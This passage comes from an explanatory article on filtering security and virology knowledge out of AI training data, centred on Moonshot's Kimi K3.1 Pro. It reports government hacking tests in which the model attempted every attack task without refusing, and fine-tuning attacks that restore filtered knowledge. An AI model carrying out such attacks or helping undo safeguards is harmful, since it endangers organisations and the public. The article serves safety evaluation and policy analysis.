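The company says that ordinary programming ability stayed high. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Measuring the filter's effect on that ability would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test. The accounts of the release also omit how Moonshot identified security data and how much it removed. Antipov says that nobody knows how hard the lost ability would be to restore. Repeating the 305-million-token attack that O'Brien and colleagues used would cost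 roughly $600 in computation at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, though the attacker would also need a cluster large enough to train the model.

### What testers found after the release

Moonshot AI published the model's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November (*Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), and TechNode reported the release on November 5 in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on three simulated corporate networks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026.

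Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the full attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that Kimi could get into a well-defended company.

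Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, even though the testers did not use a jailbreak, so refusals added no protection beyond the filter in these tests. K3 had behaved similarly in July, when British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. That test used a different simulated network, so the two sets of results can't show exactly how much Kimi improved.

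AISI's results don't measure the filter's effect either, because they include no score for an unfiltered version. They do show how much ability remained, and they are consistent with Moonshot's claim to be some months behind the best closed models. But that claim implies that a closed model and a downloadable one are equally risky once public, although only the closed model's developer can still block dangerous requests.

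### Why hacking is harder to separate than virology

A virology filter can rely on specialised vocabulary and on facts that come only from laboratory work. Hacking depends less on such facts, because a capable model can read a program's source code, guess where it will fail, and run it to check.

Much of this is ordinary debugging. Suppose a program copies a user's message into a space that holds 100 characters and never checks the message's length. A longer message will overwrite whatever the computer has stored next to that space. A programmer fixing this mistake and an attacker exploiting it both have to recognise it first. If a developer removed every example of it from the training data, the model would write unsafe code and miss the same mistake when reviewing other people's code.

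The later steps of an attack are more specialised. Turning a crash into control of the computer often means getting around protections designed to prevent this, and most programmers never learn how. A filter could target write-ups of those techniques. Moonshot's test had such protections switched on, and the released model still solved most of the tasks. It may have learned the techniques during K3's unfiltered pretraining, learned them from security text that the later filter missed, or worked them out from its general knowledge of programming. Moonshot's comparison can't show which explanation is right.

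K3 did well on general tests but badly at writing exploits, possibly because of gaps in its training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explanation, which depends on an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about exploits, and K3's training data would have been filtered by accident. This is speculation. If this explanation is right, the protection didn't last long, since K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score even with security data deliberately removed.

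Filtering reinforcement learning tasks is a further difficulty, which has mostly not arisen with biology filters. A text filter removes descriptions of a skill, but the model can still discover the skill for itself during reinforcement learning. For example, a task that rewards the model for finding out why a program crashes also rewards much of the skill needed to write exploits. Moonshot kept its debugging tasks because removing them would have damaged the abilities that most of its customers want.

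### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI applied its filter earlier in training. The company states in its model card for gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025, that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that were built for GPT-4o.

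OpenAI also studied how dangerous the models could become after an attack. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a biological threat and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

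The fine-tuned models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. gpt-oss may be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues judged that it did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's test comes closer to the real threat than a score on the unmodified model, since an attacker can fine-tune the weights and look things up. But it provides little evidence about the filter's effect, because gpt-oss and o3 differ in much more than their biology data. Moonshot's comparison estimates that effect but doesn't measure what an attacker could restore. A developer of an open-weight model would need to run OpenAI's attack on both of Moonshot's versions to learn whether filtering still makes a difference after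 fine-tuning.

OpenAI's conclusion was also specific to August 2025. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the models available then, and anyone who downloaded the weights can now attack them with better methods and data.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Maiwald and colleagues report that developers of biological models have used filtering as their main safeguard. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. It did not exclude viruses that infect bacteria, which researchers study as a possible alternative to antibiotics. The company EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3-open without a large set of viral proteins.

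Filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but only slightly worse on other proteins. This agrees with what Maiwald and colleagues found when they filtered the training data for their own models.

Evidence on Evo 2 is harder to interpret. Another research group fine-tuned it on the viral genomes left out of its training data and improved some of its dual-use abilities. There is no score for a version of Evo 2 trained on the unfiltered data, so fine-tuning may have restored all of the lost ability or only a small part of it. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own pairs of models partly to allow such a comparison.

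### What other developers disclose

Maiwald and colleagues also write that developers widely use filtering for production models, and cite documents on Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma and Dolma, an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the filters in those documents serve purposes other than removing dangerous knowledge. Meta reported in 2024 that it removed web domains likely to hold unsafe content, adult material or large amounts of personal information. The Allen Institute filtered Dolma for toxic text and personal information, and Google described its Gemma 3 filters in similar terms in 2025. A page on how to grow a virus in cell culture could pass all of these filters.

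Developers give even less detail about filtering for closed models. OpenAI was fairly specific in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, where it named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information among the material it filtered out. Google mentions "safety filtering" in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) but doesn't list subjects. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) that it used data cleaning and filtering methods such as deduplication and classification. It is unclear from this whether Anthropic used anything like the weapons filter that Chen and colleagues tested for those two models.

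Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of what a filter removes would help an attacker find replacements. But a developer could publish the share of text removed, and the model's scores with and without the filter, at little risk. Maier suggests asking other developers for the comparison Moonshot made. Without that comparison, "filtering" in a system card could mean anything from removing text that contains listed obscenities to removing most expert virology.

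### Who bears the cost

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model, and people who work in the filtered domain notice most. Predicting how mutations change a viral protein can help someone design a more dangerous virus, but it also helps vaccine researchers anticipate which variants will escape a vaccine. Filtering made ESM3-open much worse at these predictions.

A skilled laboratory can undo some of this loss as easily as an attacker can, by fine-tuning the model on public viral sequences. But a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines to keep patient records private might have nobody who can retrain it. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed a study of hepatitis B patients and an answer about antibiotic resistance. A doctor using a model trained on data filtered this way might not realise that anything was missing, because filtered models can give fluent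 wrong answers about subjects left out of their training data.

Moonshot gives the needs of defenders as a reason for not filtering out more. It argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A filter aimed only at exploit writing would leave defenders much of what they need, because finding and fixing a flaw doesn't always require a working exploit. It would still hinder some of their work, since a security team with several hundred reported flaws may write exploits to find out which ones are real and need fixing first.

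One proposal is to train two versions of a model and give the unfiltered one only to vetted users, such as vaccine laboratories and security teams. Open-weight developers would naturally publish the filtered version and keep the unfiltered one on their own servers. Moonshot has already trained an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro for its comparison, so it could in principle offer that version to defenders. But few defenders would have reason to apply, because the two versions differ by perhaps two tasks in 21.

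Restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models shows some of the difficulties, although Anthropic limits who can use them and doesn't remove knowledge from a public version. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls. A trustworthy security team at a hospital outside the United States could still be excluded, and an open-weight model may then be the best it can get. Access can also narrow later. In December, according to Martin, Anthropic announced that it would stop all customers from using Claude to break encryption, which security researchers do to find weak systems before attackers do.

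Vetting would probably work best for large institutions with a clear purpose and staff to handle an application. A small clinic or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software would find it harder to qualify. Developers who rely on vetted access therefore still have a reason to keep the public version's filter narrow.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which could pose large-scale risks. Signatories have to assess several of these risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks.

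The Code does not require them to filter training data. It lists filtering and cleaning the data as one example of a safety measure, alongside monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users at first. Its example of filtering is removing data that could give a model a tendency to write out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

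Signatories have to choose measures that are robust enough under attack, including fine-tuning attacks, and take into account how they release the model. This standard is hard to meet for an open-weight model whose main safeguard is a training data filter, because fine-tuning has easily restored removed knowledge in experiments. A signatory would have to argue that the data needed to restore the knowledge is hard to get, or that the model would not be too dangerous even after an attack, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss.

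The Code could also improve disclosure, though mainly to regulators. Signatories describe their safety measures in a report to the EU's AI Office, and have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. So outside researchers may still not learn what a filter removed or how well it worked.
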